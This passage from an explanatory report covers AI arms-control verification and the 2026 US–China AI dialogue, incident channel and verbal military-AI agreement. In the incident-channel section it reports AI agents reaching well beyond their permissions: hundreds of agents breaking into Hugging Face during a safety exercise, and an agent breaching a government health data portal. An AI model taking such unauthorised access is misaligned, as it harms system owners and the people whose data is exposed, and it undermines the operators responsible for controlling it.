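The most important difference for inspectors may be that AI models can be copied. If inspectors returned to Iran, they could weigh the enriched uranium and compare it with the IAEA's estimate. No similar measurement would show that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Inspectors might control the chips needed to run it, but a hidden copy would become useful again as soon as someone obtained enough of them. A coercer that demanded a model's destruction could therefore never be sure the target had complied. A limit on future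 training would be easier to check, because training would require many chips for a long time.

The pace of AI development would also make a coerced agreement harder to maintain. The channels of Edo Bay were the same when Perry returned after seven months, but AI could advance considerably in that time. An inspection agreement would therefore need frequent visits or permanent monitors, and the parties would have to revise its limits regularly. Each revision would require another negotiation and give the weaker side a new reason to suspect that the demands would keep growing.

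Threats alone are least likely to work when both countries are vulnerable, because each can retaliate, as China did by restricting rare earth exports. But mutual vulnerability can also support agreement. The Soviet Union accepted satellite observation only when it had satellites of its own to protect. If Washington and Beijing come to fear an AI accident as much as they fear each other, they could reach a reciprocal agreement that a one-sided threat could not produce.

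### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as placing it under the existing trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "SI", for "super intelligence".

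Neither country had to threaten the other to get this far. That summer, both had seen what could go wrong when about 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company in the same way, Washington would need a way to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack.

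The September announcements did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also said that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

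On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later his government restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

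Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as covering only "major" military actions. The difference is large, since armed forces make thousands of minor decisions a day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill, because the evidence of whether a person or a machine chose a target would be in the armed forces' own records.

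The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Nothing they had announced by then would give either country access to the other's models, records or data centres. Exchanging test methods does not let one side test the other's system. A government using an incident channel decides what to report, so it could explain an accident and still conceal the project that caused it.

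The United States and the Soviet Union began with a hotline in 1963, nine years before the ABM Treaty protected their satellites and 24 years before they agreed to inspect each other's missile bases. There may be less time to reach agreements on AI, and the politics are unfavourable for now. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a freeze. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
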